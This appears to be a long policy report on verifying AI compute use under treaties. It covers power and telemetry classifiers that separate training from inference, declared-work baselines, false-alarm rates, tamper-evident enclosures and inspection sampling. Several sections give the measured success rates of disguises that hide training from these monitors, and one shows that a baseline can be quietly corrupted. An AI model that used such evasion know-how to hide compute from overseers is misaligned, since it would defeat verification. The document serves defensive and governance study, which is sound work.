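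The most direct approach is to record many workloads of known type and train a program, called a classifier, to tell the types apart. Rahman and Tajdari did this in June with nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use, each taken once a second. The readings reveal nothing about the model or its data, and collecting them doesn't measurably slow the chip.

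The study used 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a newer data-centre chip than the H100. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other jobs such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. A random forest, which takes a vote among several hundred decision trees, classified the readings 30 seconds at a time.

The classifier was right 98.2% of the time, recognising 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of everything else. These figures are slightly high because the test held out individual runs, so the classifier could have learned from other runs of the same program. When Rahman and Tajdari held out each ordinary program entirely, accuracy averaged 97.6%. The classifier also worked well on unfamiliar chips. When fitted to eight of the GPU models, it was more than 99% accurate on the ninth.

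To test the classifier against evasion, they spent five rounds devising ways to disguise training and then refitting the classifier. After refitting, it caught every disguise of a kind it had examples of. Against kinds they had left out, it averaged 95.2%, or 92.2% if the average includes disguises designed with inside knowledge of an earlier version. (Gargiulo and Kulp cite 98.2% for this average, but that is the overall accuracy.) The classifier caught 43% of one group of inside-knowledge disguises and 87% of the other.

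Disguised training across several chips was much easier to catch, at 99.6% or better. This matters more than the 43% for a single chip, since leading models are trained on thousands of chips. But the largest test used only eight. Rahman and Tajdari expect larger runs to remain distinctive because their chips must communicate so much, which is plausible but untested.

All of these results assume that the operator can't alter the readings, but current chips don't guarantee this. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (February 2026), Monfared, Ganji and colleagues looked for signals that would stay reliable even if the operator controlled both the GPU and the computer around it. Their verifier sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer, which comes late if other work is competing for the chip.

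One test fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and, at unpredictable moments, requires a calculation that uses it. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for another job, the answer takes over 350 milliseconds longer. The two cases were easy to tell apart in 550 measurements. When a model with 72 billion parameters ran on the same chip, it pushed some of the data out of memory and the delay appeared.

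These tests show that a chip is in use, but not what it is running. Monfared and colleagues ran their puzzles alongside inference, but did not try to distinguish inference from training and reported no false-positive or false-negative rates. Another GPU of the same model could also answer the puzzles in the chip's place. The memory test fills most of an 80-gigabyte H100's memory, so it would best suit chips that are supposed to be idle.

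### Measuring from outside

A verifier can measure the current flowing into a chip instead of trusting the chip's own readings. Gargiulo and Kulp did this in September on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip of the same generation as the H100 but with more memory. Amodo Design hosted the chip through a service that gives security researchers access to GPUs already fitted with sensors. The probe, a loop clamped around the chip's power cables, took 10 million readings a second.

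They made 930 five-second recordings of undisguised work, covering 17 openly available language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier, also built from random forests, was 97% accurate on models that were not in its training data. When they cut the probe's sampling rate 256-fold, accuracy was still about 95%, so a much cheaper instrument might be enough.

Another 680 recordings covered four disguises, all of which slowed training. On the four models with reported slowdowns, the operator lost between 28% and 69% of normal training speed. At the upper end, a run would take 3.3 times as long or need 3.3 times as many chips. When each disguise was left out of the classifier's examples in turn, the classifier still caught at least 99% of the recordings for three disguises and 48–88% for the fourth, depending on the model.

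An extra rule that looks for the optimiser's brief drop in power raised the last figure to at least 98%. But Gargiulo and Kulp wrote the rule after seeing that disguise succeed, so the result doesn't show how well the detector would work against an unfamiliar one. They also set the rule's threshold so that it would raise no false alarms on their ordinary recordings, but it did add some on recordings they had kept out of the calibration.

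A larger problem is that all their inference was prefill. A chip serving customers also spends time on decode, so the 97% is weak evidence of how often the classifier would mistake an ordinary inference service for training. Even for prefill, the result did not replicate well. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on new recordings from an H200, also hosted by Amodo. The one fitted to disguised workloads labelled every five-second window of prefill readings as training. The other wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the prefill but missed one hidden training run completely. The two experiments used different sampling rates and filtering, which may explain part of the failure, but the instruments used to verify a treaty would also differ from site to site.

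Putting a probe on every chip would be expensive, so Kimpson and colleagues asked in October whether one meter could monitor a whole facility. They had no facility to measure, so they simulated the power traces. Their detector searches five minutes of readings for the once-a-second training cycle. Hot chips and congested networks make the cycle's frequency vary, so the detector divides the trace into overlapping 16-second pieces, finds the strong frequencies in each, and looks for one that shifts only gradually from piece to piece.

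At a 1% false-alarm rate, this method caught at least 96% of undisguised training, however much the cycle drifted. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98% when the cycle was steady but only 23% when it drifted moderately. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less. Detection fell to 32% when readings were averaged over a full second, which smooths away much of the cycle.

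Kimpson and colleagues tested eight disguises at various strengths, for a total of 46 settings. The detector caught at least 95% of windows in 43 of those settings. The most effective disguise hid 73% of windows. In a small real training run, it required 93% more computation to reach the same model quality, and a less effective version required 267% more. Both figures come from a model with 30 million parameters and could be quite different for a leading model.

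The simulation is weakest on inference. Its training traces follow published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues wrote the inference model themselves and have not checked it against a real facility. Their detector also recognises a rhythm that sources other than training can produce. Servers processing a large batch of requests in step could produce one, and so can the circuit that manages a GPU's power. Equipment that smooths a data centre's demand to help the grid could erase the signal, unless the verifier puts a meter between that equipment and the chips.

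### Checking the work against a declaration

A verifier can ask the operator to declare all permitted work, record what that work looks like, and flag anything else, instead of looking for training. Hidden training then has to resemble the declared work to go unnoticed, not merely look unlike training. Declarations also help the verifier estimate how much computation could be hidden. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that total power alone sets only a loose limit on that amount, and that the limit is much tighter if the verifier can rerun the declared work.

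Kimpson tested this approach in November. The declared work was decode, prefill and idling on one H200, using one small model (168 million parameters). Kimpson fitted a detector to recordings of that work alone, set its alarm threshold with separate recordings, and ran it continuously over a test day. An alarm began when three of five successive windows looked unfamiliar.

The test day contained 192 episodes of hidden training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. Kimpson excluded four that the recording had cut short, and the monitor caught the other 188, with a median delay of three seconds. Kimpson's count includes 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already on. A classifier that Kimpson trained on examples from the same chip also caught all 188, so the episodes were too easy to show which method is better at finding hidden training. The two methods did differ in their false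 alarms.

| | Trained classifier | Declared baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings it needs | Training, inference and other work, ideally with disguises | The declared work only |
| What an alarm means | The work resembles training | The work differs from the declaration |
| Alarms in 0.475 hours of decode | 3 | 0 |
| Alarms in 8.35 hours of idling | 0 | 1 |
| Time in alarm during undeclared non-AI work | 0% | 99.8% |
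| Hidden episodes caught | 188 of 188 | 188 of 188 |

The 99.8% is correct, because nobody had declared that work. But it shows that operators would have to declare even harmless work to avoid an alarm. An undeclared climate simulation will trigger the same alarm as the secret training of a model, and the strength of the alarm doesn't help to tell them apart.

Some mistakes in the baseline are obvious, but others give no visible sign. When Kimpson left idling out of the baseline, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time, which any inspector would have noticed. But when just 18 windows of training were added to the 340 windows of declared work used to set the threshold, the monitor stopped detecting one kind of hidden training and raised no extra alarms on declared work. A lack of alarms therefore doesn't show that the monitor is working. Inspectors would have to witness the recordings,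 and afterwards run known training from time to time to check that the monitor still detects it. That training has to resemble the declared work closely, because Kimpson's damaged monitor could still catch the more obvious kind.

Inspectors would also have to come back, because a baseline recorded within about four minutes on one day flagged 29% of the same decode work on other days. Baselines that covered several days were much more stable, but Kimpson had only five days of recordings and three kinds of declared work. A cloud company serving hundreds of models under changing demand would have far more to declare, and nobody has measured how much the work of recording would grow.

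### False alarms across 100,000 chips

Kimpson's baseline monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,400 false alarms an hour if the alarms were independent.

The true rate could be much higher or lower. The chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, and the one alarm came while it was idle. It spent less than half an hour on decode, too short to rule out a rate of 6.3 alarms an hour, or 630,000 an hour across the cluster. Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate of 3.06% would mean about 3,000 chips wrongly flagged in any 30-second window.

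Suppose inspectors could look into one false alarm a day. At 11,400 false alarms an hour, the monitors would produce about 273,000 a day, so further checks would have to dismiss all but one. Two independent checks could do this if each wrongly confirmed no more than one false alarm in about 520.

Kimpson's results suggest that the baseline and the classifier could check each other. They raised false alarms during different kinds of work, so requiring both to agree would have eliminated false alarms on declared work. But both analyse the same current from the same probe, so they may often fail together. A better second check would use different evidence, such as rerunning a sample of the declared work.

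A day without false alarms also proves little. If a test records none, testers can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about three per test period. Inspectors who can handle one false alarm a day from 100,000 chips need a rate of at most one per 100,000 chip-days. Demonstrating that would take about 300,000 chip-days without a false alarm, which means running 1,000 chips for 300 days or all 100,000 for three.

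Pooling alarms from many chips looks more promising, because a large training run occupies many chips at once. In a cluster of 100 groups of 1,000 chips, with one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, each group would have about 1.9 false alarms a minute. If false alarms were independent, 11 or more would start in the same group within the same minute about 0.7 times a day across the cluster. Real training on all 1,000 chips in a group would set off hundreds of alarms even if the detector caught only half the chips, so the verifier could safely ignore any group with fewer than 11 alarms in a minute.

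But the alarms would often not be independent. If the operator begins serving a new model, or a software update changes how the chips draw power, all 1,000 may raise an alarm in the same minute. Pooling removes random errors but not shared ones. A busy company changes its software and models often, so the operator would have to declare such changes in advance, and inspectors would have to update the baseline each time.

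Kimpson and colleagues combine evidence over time. For each five-minute window, they calculate *p*, roughly the share of innocent simulated windows that score at least as high. They convert *p* into a factor, 1/(2√*p*), and multiply a running total by each window's factor. A window with *p* = 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, while an ordinary one with *p* = 0.5 multiplies it by 0.7. The alarm sounds when the total passes 1,000, which takes five windows in a row at *p* = 0.01, or 25 minutes.

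The method raised a false alarm on 3 of 2,000 simulated innocent days. Within a day, it also caught 87% of the training runs that used the most effective disguise. One meter covers the entire facility, so nobody has to multiply the false-alarm rate by 100,000. If the verifier restarted the test every day, a facility would have a false alarm about once every two years. A real facility could have more, because an innocent load with a training-like rhythm might run for weeks.

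### When training is mostly inference

Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and inference less clear. In this kind of training, a model generates several answers to each problem, a program or another model scores them, and an update makes the better answers more likely. The updated model then generates the next set. Developers have used this method heavily to teach models to reason through long problems.

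Generating answers during reinforcement learning is inference, done with the same software that serves customers, and it can take most of the training time. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, cite earlier measurements of about 70%, 85% and over 90% of each training step. Their own measurements were 49% for ordinary answers and 58% for longer ones. *EfficientRollout* (2026) gives an average of 64% for a model with 7 billion parameters. Generation probably accounts for a smaller share of the arithmetic than of the time because, as *SortedRL* (2026) notes, memory speed limits it.

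Long reinforcement learning steps would be difficult for the detectors. *SortedRL* puts one round of generation at 15–20 minutes for a leading reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. If a round took 17 minutes and made up 85% of the step, everything else would take three minutes, and many five-minute windows would contain only inference. Some systems generate and update at the same time, and if they use separate chips for each, the generating chips may never perform a backward pass. None of the 2026 experiments lists reinforcement learning among its tested workloads.

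Those chips are physically doing inference, but their output is used to train a new model, so better sensors would not settle whether they are training. A verifier might look for the updated parameters that have to reach them after each round, which ordinary serving doesn't require. Someone would still have to decide whether a rule on training covers generating that output.

Inference also matters more than it did when governments wrote their thresholds. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that developers can now make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer, sampling many answers or giving it tools. None of the EU, American and British measures that Ansari reviewed covers this. In Ansari's hypothetical example, a capability that would need 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that uses more compute per answer.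 The second model would fall below both the European threshold and the former American one. Ansari still considers training thresholds useful as a first screen.

Telling training from inference is therefore most useful at clusters where an agreement bans all training. Aaron Scher and colleagues proposed an agreement in 2025 that would permit inference but restrict or ban large training runs, and a detector could help enforce it at sites declared inference-only. It would help much less at a site where the operator may do some training, because the declared baseline would have to include training. Kimpson found that the detector no longer flagged ordinary training once training of the same kind made up 7% of its baseline recordings.

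### What study and measurement contributed

Researchers had described the problem for years. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed monitoring chips to enforce rules on large training runs. In November 2024, Scher and Lisa Thiergart described both the trained classifier and the declared baseline. They also listed open questions about baselines, including how long a recording would stay valid, how finely to define a workload and how often alarms would occur. Kimpson organised the November experiment around that list, which saved the work of deciding what to measure.

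But the list could not provide the answers, and getting the first ones took surprisingly little time. Rahman and Tajdari's runs took about 117 GPU-hours, less than five days on a single chip. Kimpson recorded for 23.4 hours. Neither study needed new chips or Nvidia's help, so researchers in this part of the field could probably have measured error rates a year or two earlier.

Amodo's shared equipment also made it easier for researchers to check one another's work. Gargiulo and Kulp released their recordings and classifiers, and within three months Kimpson showed that the classifiers could fail on someone else's data. A careful reader of the September paper might have worried that all of its inference was prefill, but only testing could have revealed that one of its classifiers would mislabel every window of another researcher's prefill.

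The simulation had a different use, letting verifiers learn how fast a facility meter has to be without waiting for a facility to test it on. Kimpson and colleagues plan to repeat the work with real training on many GPUs but do not yet have the equipment. Until somebody does this, the largest real test is still Rahman and Tajdari's, on eight chips, and the evidence for whole data centres comes only from simulation.

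Every experiment used Nvidia chips, so nobody knows how well the methods work on chips from AMD, Huawei, Google or Amazon. Nobody has tested them on a service with many simultaneous customers either. The same people built the detectors and the disguises, and Kimpson's disguises did not adapt to the monitor at all. An independent team with a few months and a reason to beat the detectors might produce much better disguises. Rahman and Tajdari have published their code and invited others to try.

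## Stopping or exposing physical tampering

A workload detector depends on accurate readings, and an operator who can open a server may be able to falsify them. Because the server is in the operator's own building, the tampering can go on for months without anyone else seeing it.

Some of the tools for inspecting and altering chips are getting cheaper. O'Gara and colleagues mention scanning electron microscopes, which can image a chip's circuits, and focused ion beams, which can alter them. Chip factories use similar methods to find out why chips fail. As chips become more complex, it gets harder for attackers to find the circuit they want to change and for defenders to find the change.

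### What the terms mean

O'Gara and colleagues call a device tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the skill and money to tamper with it. A tamper-resistant device is too expensive for some of those attackers to tamper with, but not all. A tamper-evident device lets an inspector tell quickly and cheaply that somebody got in, but it doesn't keep anybody out. A tamper-responsive device (their term is "tamper-respondent") detects the attack and reacts, for example by deleting its keys.

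By these definitions, a device can be tamper-proof only against a particular attacker. Tamper evidence and tamper response are different functions, not grades of strength, and one enclosure can provide both. O'Gara and colleagues think some research will need stricter definitions that specify what each party wants to keep secret, unaltered or working.

### How an enclosure detects a break-in

The first generation of protective enclosures had a mesh of fine conductors in the walls. A circuit inside constantly measured the mesh's electrical resistance and raised an alarm if drilling or cutting changed it. Other designs measure the mesh's capacitance (its ability to store electric charge), or send radio waves around the inside of the enclosure and detect changes in how they reflect. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that the researchers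 behind one radio prototype had tested its detection only with metal probes. Extra sensors can detect lasers, radiation, abnormal voltages and sudden temperature changes.

All of this needs power, even while the device is in a warehouse or on a lorry, and the device is unguarded if the battery runs down. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using several layers of batteries. If somebody removes a large outer battery, smaller ones inside trigger the response after a delay long enough for ordinary maintenance. Capacitors could supply the last bit of energy if the batteries fail faster than expected.

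Key-generating enclosures are meant to work without a battery. They rely on a physical unclonable function, a kind of fingerprint that comes from tiny manufacturing variations. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes a version that uses a capacitive mesh. When the device starts up, a circuit measures small differences in capacitance across the mesh and calculates a key from them, which decrypts the device's other secrets. If somebody has drilled through the wall while the power was off, the measurements will differ, the key will be wrong, and the secrets will stay encrypted. Once the device is running, the same circuit can monitor the mesh and delete the key if anything changes.

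The weather also changes the measurements. An enclosure that tolerates too little variation will lock out an honest owner on a hot day, while one that tolerates too much may fail to detect a small hole made by a careful attacker. The right tolerance would probably be harder to find for an AI chip that keeps moving between idle and full power.

Petrie and Aarne add that generating the key may take seconds, while some attacks require a reaction within milliseconds, so a key-generating enclosure would still need active monitoring while running. The key also travels along wires inside the device whenever the device uses it, so designers would have to place those wires where nobody could reach them without first destroying the enclosure.

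Ansari describes a proposal by James Petrie that, instead of an enclosure, uses thousands of small security blocks scattered across the chip. Each block would control an essential circuit and shut it down without a valid licence, so an attacker would have to defeat a great many of them. At 40,000 transistors per block, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. But Ansari doubts that 40,000 would be enough if each block also had to disguise its power use and detect interference. An enclosure lets designers concentrate their defences on one boundary, though a single hole may be enough to get past it.

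### What happens after detection

The usual response to tampering is to erase the chip's keys, as some commercial security modules already do. Without its keys, the chip can no longer sign reports, but its arithmetic circuits still work. O'Gara and colleagues point out that protecting information is easier than removing a function, because a device can delete information but generally has to damage its hardware to remove a function.

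A designer could try to get around this by making the chip depend on a secret, such as firmware that only the enclosure's key can decrypt. Petrie and Aarne think this might not stop a sophisticated attacker. The same firmware would run on many chips, so the attacker would need to obtain it only once, perhaps from one employee of the manufacturer.

Permanent damage is more reliable in principle. The chip could contain thousands of antifuses, tiny gaps that a high voltage turns into permanent connections, and work only while these form a particular pattern. The response to tampering would permanently change that pattern. Antifuses have to be part of the original chip design, so they can't be added to chips already sold. For those, capacitors on the circuit board could release a damaging surge of voltage.

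The verifier also has to know that a device has responded to tampering, or the operator might repair it and put it back into service. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator regularly signal that all is well, and that somebody investigate any accelerator that stops signaling.

Seals and cameras are simpler. Petrie and colleagues recommend research on using them to reveal tampering with accelerators already in service. Nuclear inspectors use both, and most data centres already have cameras. Some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be hard to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing.

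Suitable cameras aren't easy to buy either. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes the tamper-proof cameras designed for the International Atomic Energy Agency as ideal, but they aren't commercially available. It suggests instead an ordinary security camera that has a protected chip and digital certificates, but notes that the available documents don't confirm that the camera records the time and place in its images. Without that information, a verifier would have trouble ruling out footage from another day or room.

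*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a system that requires physical security, including access controls and guarding. Builders could in principle assemble the system from off-the-shelf parts and fit it to existing AI hardware, but the guarding would have to last as long as the verifier relied on the results.

### Why small security modules are a poor guide

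Enclosures of this kind have protected cryptographic modules, small devices that store and use keys, for decades. The highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for these modules, is Level 4. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices at that level, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although an older IBM model had been broken.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The makers publish too little about their defences for outside experts to judge them on paper, and a state that had found a way in would have good reason to keep it secret. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures now available, but they find it hard to estimate how much it would cost to open each additional device.

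An AI chip would also be harder to enclose securely than the electronics in these modules. Much of the research behind the modules concerns smart cards and other low-power devices. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater, and all of that heat has to get out through the protected boundary. A boundary between the chip and its cooler must be very thin and conduct heat very well, while one around both has to let air or liquid through. Petrie and Aarne suggest metal foam that lets air through without leaving a straight path for a tool. For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside. Both ideas seem plausible, but they add parts that have to stay secure and carry heat without leaking.

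An AI accelerator combines processing chips and memory chips on a shared base, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker might separate these and reassemble them differently. Reports in November 2023 described assembly lines converting consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. One defence is for the components to check one another's identities and operate only with parts they recognise. This would also make it harder for an honest technician to replace a faulty part.

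Repairs are frequent. Petrie and Aarne note that Meta's Llama 3 training run, which used 16,000 H100s, was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware issues, or no more than seven hardware faults a day. Many of these may have needed only a restart, or involved a cable or some other part outside the chip. But suppose every fault had required opening an enclosure. If each enclosure held 72 chips, as one of Nvidia's large racks does, a repair would expose all 72 instead of the single chip exposed when each has its own enclosure, and technicians would have to open every rack about once a month.

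Large enclosures are quicker to design because they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip. One way to avoid opening them for repairs is to include spare chips and leave the broken ones in place. This is easier in Nvidia's racks, where the chips connect through central switches, than in Google's grids, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others. But at the highest fault rate consistent with Meta's figures, a 72-chip rack would have about 33 faults in three years, so spares would make sense only if most faults could be fixed from outside.

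False triggers are the other operating problem. If each chip's tamper sensor went off by mistake once in 100 years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have 1,000 false triggers a year, or nearly three a day. A 116-day training run on 30,000 chips would have about 95. Developers could probably tolerate the interruptions, given that Meta had more than eight a day with about half as many chips. Losing hardware would be harder to accept. If each false trigger destroyed a $30,000 chip, the 100,000-chip cluster would lose $30 million a year, or 1% of what its chips cost.

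Erasing keys would be much cheaper, but somebody would have to restore the keys in 1,000 chips a year. The false triggers would also help hide an attack. If an operator ruined 30 more chips while learning how to open them, the yearly total would still be within its normal variation. So the verifier would have to examine the triggered devices, not just count them.

### What AI chips have now

The main protection on current AI chips is the trusted execution environment, together with secure boot and attestation. But Ansari cites the 2024 RAND report's warning that these features don't protect the GPU itself from physical attack.

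*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, an article from October 2025, describes attacks that let someone with physical access to a server pass off a compromised machine as a secure one. Intel, AMD and Nvidia exclude physical attacks from what their enclaves are meant to withstand. That limit is reasonable when a cloud company guards the building for its customers, but under a treaty, the party that controls the building is the one suspected of tampering.

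Trusted execution environments can now span many GPUs, which they couldn't in the H100 generation. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced at CES 2026, extends the protection to a whole rack and encrypts the links among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. A run on 30,000 chips would take 417 such racks, so a verifier would still have to combine reports from many racks. Encrypted links make it harder to eavesdrop between chips, but they can't show that nobody has altered the chips.

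Manufacturers have started to build physical protection into other kinds of chip. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) describes a product line, announced in November, that has a layer of sensors bonded to the entire back of the main chip. The chip won't start if anyone has removed or tampered with that layer. These are reprogrammable chips for uses such as defence and finance, not accelerators for training large models. On an accelerator, a layer between the chip and its cooler would have to let far more heat through.

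However, AMD is also aiming the chips at data-centre networking, and Petrie and Aarne would most like to put a guarantee processor on the network card. A protected chip of this kind might therefore be useful there before anyone can make one for the accelerator. The connection between the network card and the accelerator would still need to be defended.

In a hiring post, jonathan h says that the start-up TamperSec develops physical enclosures for AI hardware that prevent even nanometre-scale changes to the chips. Cankaya and colleagues include these enclosures among the solutions that others have proposed. We would need a detailed account from outsiders who had tried to get in to know how well the enclosures work against a skilled attacker, because a company's description of its own product can't establish that.

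The response has also been tested physically. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a talk at the BSides Las Vegas security conference, reports eight attempts to destroy an Nvidia P100, an older data-centre GPU. Four destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had no clear effect. The speaker calls the approach suitable for immediate deployment, which is hard to reconcile with those results. It had also not yet been connected to a tamper sensor or certified as safe to transport and handle. The trials show that a destructive response can fail even when the experimenters choose the moment to set it off.

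Commercial demand may pay for some of the development of tamper resistance. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for accelerators that protect the models on them even when somebody physically attacks the hardware. Petrie and Aarne expect companies to develop tamper resistance for this reason, so they would spend public research money on tamper evidence first. But security against thieves only partly overlaps with governance, because a company that will maintain an enclosure and report a breach to protect its model may do neither when the enclosure is there to monitor the company.

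### Evidence or response

Petrie and Aarne argue that evidence of tampering is enough to verify past use, but that binding future use needs a response to tampering. Their argument depends on what the operator stands to lose. A verifier who finds a broken seal can disregard that device's reports and treat the break as a possible violation, so an operator who wants to stay in the agreement has a reason not to break the seals. That reason no longer applies once a government has decided to leave the agreement.

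The first half of the argument holds only if someone checks the seals in time. With yearly inspections, a 116-day training run could produce a finished model long before the verifier saw the broken seals and learned of the violation.

Tamper evidence also does little about stolen secrets. A key copied out of one device keeps working after that device has gone missing or been scrapped, and an attacker may need to open only one device to steal a valuable model. In both cases the damage is done before an inspector arrives, so verification probably needs devices that erase their keys when tampered with and also show signs of entry, but it doesn't need devices that destroy themselves.

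Petrie and Aarne warn that a state helping to design the enclosure could steer the design towards a weakness that only its own experts know how to exploit. The state might then alter the chips and leave the seals looking intact. Random inspections and intelligence work would make this riskier for the state, but a verifier would also want its own specialists to have tried to break the design.

Even if chips respond to tampering, a state that no longer cares about being caught could put thousands of specialists to work on defeating the response and, once they had a method, apply it to one chip after another. The response would then only delay the state, for a period that depends on how long each chip takes. If 100 teams could each free one chip a day, they would need 300 days to free 30,000 chips, or 30 days if each team could free ten a day.

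Changing hardware often would help the defender. O'Gara and colleagues assume that accelerators last about three years, or that upgrades come every two, so a weakness in one generation may be gone from the next. They also suggest varying chip designs so that one method of attack works on only some chips. This would slow an attacker, but each design would need its own testing.

A destructive response also creates a new danger, because anyone able to trigger it could wreck a rival's data centre. Petrie and Aarne mention the risk that states might plant ways to sabotage accelerators. A government might reasonably accept seals on its chips but refuse a device that could destroy those chips, especially if the agreement only requires reports.

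### How many devices to inspect

Inspectors can examine a random sample of devices instead of every one. Suppose an operator has altered 1% of the devices in a large cluster, and inspectors always notice when a device they examine has been altered. Each random inspection then has a 99% chance of finding nothing. The chance that 299 inspections all find nothing is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%, so 299 inspections give a 95% chance of finding at least one altered device. If inspectors notice an altered device only half the time, each inspection has a 99.5% chance of finding nothing, and they need 598 inspections for the same 95% chance.

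| Share of devices altered | Inspections needed if the inspector always notices | Inspections needed if the inspector notices half the time |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 8 | 17 |
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

These numbers depend on the share of altered chips and hardly at all on the size of a large cluster. When cheating has to be widespread, inspectors need to examine very few chips. If an operator hid a third of a training run by altering the counters on a third of the chips, inspectors would probably catch it by examining eight. But if altering ten chips among 100,000 is enough, for example to carry training updates between groups that are supposed to be separate, inspectors would have to examine about 26,000 chips for the same 95% chance of catching it.

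Inspectors can also spread their checks over time, as long as tampering leaves a permanent mark. If 1% of the chips had been tampered with, inspectors checking 100 a month would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of them in the first month. That chance would rise to 95% by the end of the third month, before the 116-day run ends.

Petrie and Aarne point out that a dishonest operator might alter only as many devices as it could plausibly report as lost. A sample of 299 would contain about three altered devices on average. If the operator could claim, after inspectors had drawn the sample, that those three had recently failed and been scrapped, the inspection would find nothing. Operators would therefore have to report losses before the draw, and inspectors would have to treat an unexplained missing device much like a broken seal.

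Honest operators also need protection from false alarms. If wear or clumsy maintenance made 1% of untampered seals look broken, inspecting 299 of them would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that looked broken. A single bad seal could therefore hardly count as proof of cheating, and inspectors would need a more careful second test, probably in a laboratory.

The weakest assumption, in the last column of the table, is that each inspection succeeds or fails independently of the others. In practice, inspections would often miss tampering for the same reason. If an attacker found a way to open the casing without leaving a visible trace, an inspector would miss every altered device, and more inspections of the same kind wouldn't help, though cutting some devices open might. Ansari describes a scheme for auditing AI companies whose highest level includes short-notice visits and destructive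 tests on samples of hardware, but the scheme's designers judged that level not yet feasible.

The need to keep tampering secret within the operator's own organisation is a separate obstacle to large-scale cheating. Petrie and Aarne cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees helped make changes that let cars pass tests they should have failed. They think a state could involve hundreds of people. A leak is not guaranteed, but altering 10,000 chips requires many more people than altering ten.

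### What paper can settle and what it can't

Much of this can be worked out without building anything. Negotiators have to decide whom the enclosure must keep out and whether they want reports on past use or control over future use. Analysts can then determine whether evidence of tampering is enough, how many altered devices would matter and how many inspections to pay for. They can also look for gaps in the procedures, such as the excuse that a device was lost. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* invites critics to look for flaws in its design on paper before anyone attacks it in a laboratory, which takes little effort and can reveal such gaps.

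Study is much less useful for judging the strength of an enclosure, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. Petrie and Aarne mention rumours of more advanced protections in American government projects, and suggest that governments with access to classified work may be better able to judge whether an enclosure could withstand an attack by another state. Their judgment wouldn't be enough for a treaty, because the other side would have no reason to accept it.

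They estimate that adapting existing methods of tamper evidence to data-centre accelerators would take two to ten person-years, with results ready for use in one to three years. The work would include maintenance rules, tests in realistic conditions and, ideally, attacks by an outside team. This is a small project compared with designing a new chip, and it would supply figures that were only assumed in the calculations above.

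One unanswered question is how often inspectors would notice that an enclosure had been opened. Testers could open some enclosures, close them again as neatly as possible, and mix them with untouched ones. If inspectors who didn't know which were which identified all of 59 altered enclosures, the testers could be 95% confident that inspectors would detect that method of attack at least 95% of the time. Measuring how often enclosures trigger falsely would take longer. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one false trigger per enclosure every 100 years, testers would need about 300 enclosure-years without one, such as 300 enclosures running for a year or 1,200 for three months.

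Most of those enclosures wouldn't need a $30,000 chip inside. An electric heater could supply the 1,200 watts, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest starting with reprogrammable chips if AI chip designers won't cooperate. The final attacks would have to be on real accelerators, because their packaging and connections may offer ways in that a substitute lacks. The attackers would also have to open many copies of the same enclosure. The first might take them weeks and the hundredth an hour, and the later time shows whether a state could alter thousands.

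## Counting training compute so that others believe the count

A chip that nobody has tampered with can still give a misleading total, depending on which operations its designers choose to count. Even perfect meters would leave unsolved how to combine tens of thousands of readings without counting any work twice, and how to show which model the total belongs to.

### What counts as an operation

Developers usually estimate training compute from the size of the model and the number of training tokens. In the forward pass, a model does about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter it uses on each token. The backward pass brings the total to about six. A model that uses one trillion parameters and is trained on 20 trillion tokens would therefore need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same as the 116-day run in the earlier example.

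The formula leaves out some of the work of relating tokens to one another. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) calculates that this omitted work equals the work done by the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, once the text's length in tokens is about three times the model's width (how many numbers the model uses to represent a token). For a width of 10,000, this happens at about 30,000 tokens, so the formula could give a figure well below the true one for a model trained on long documents.

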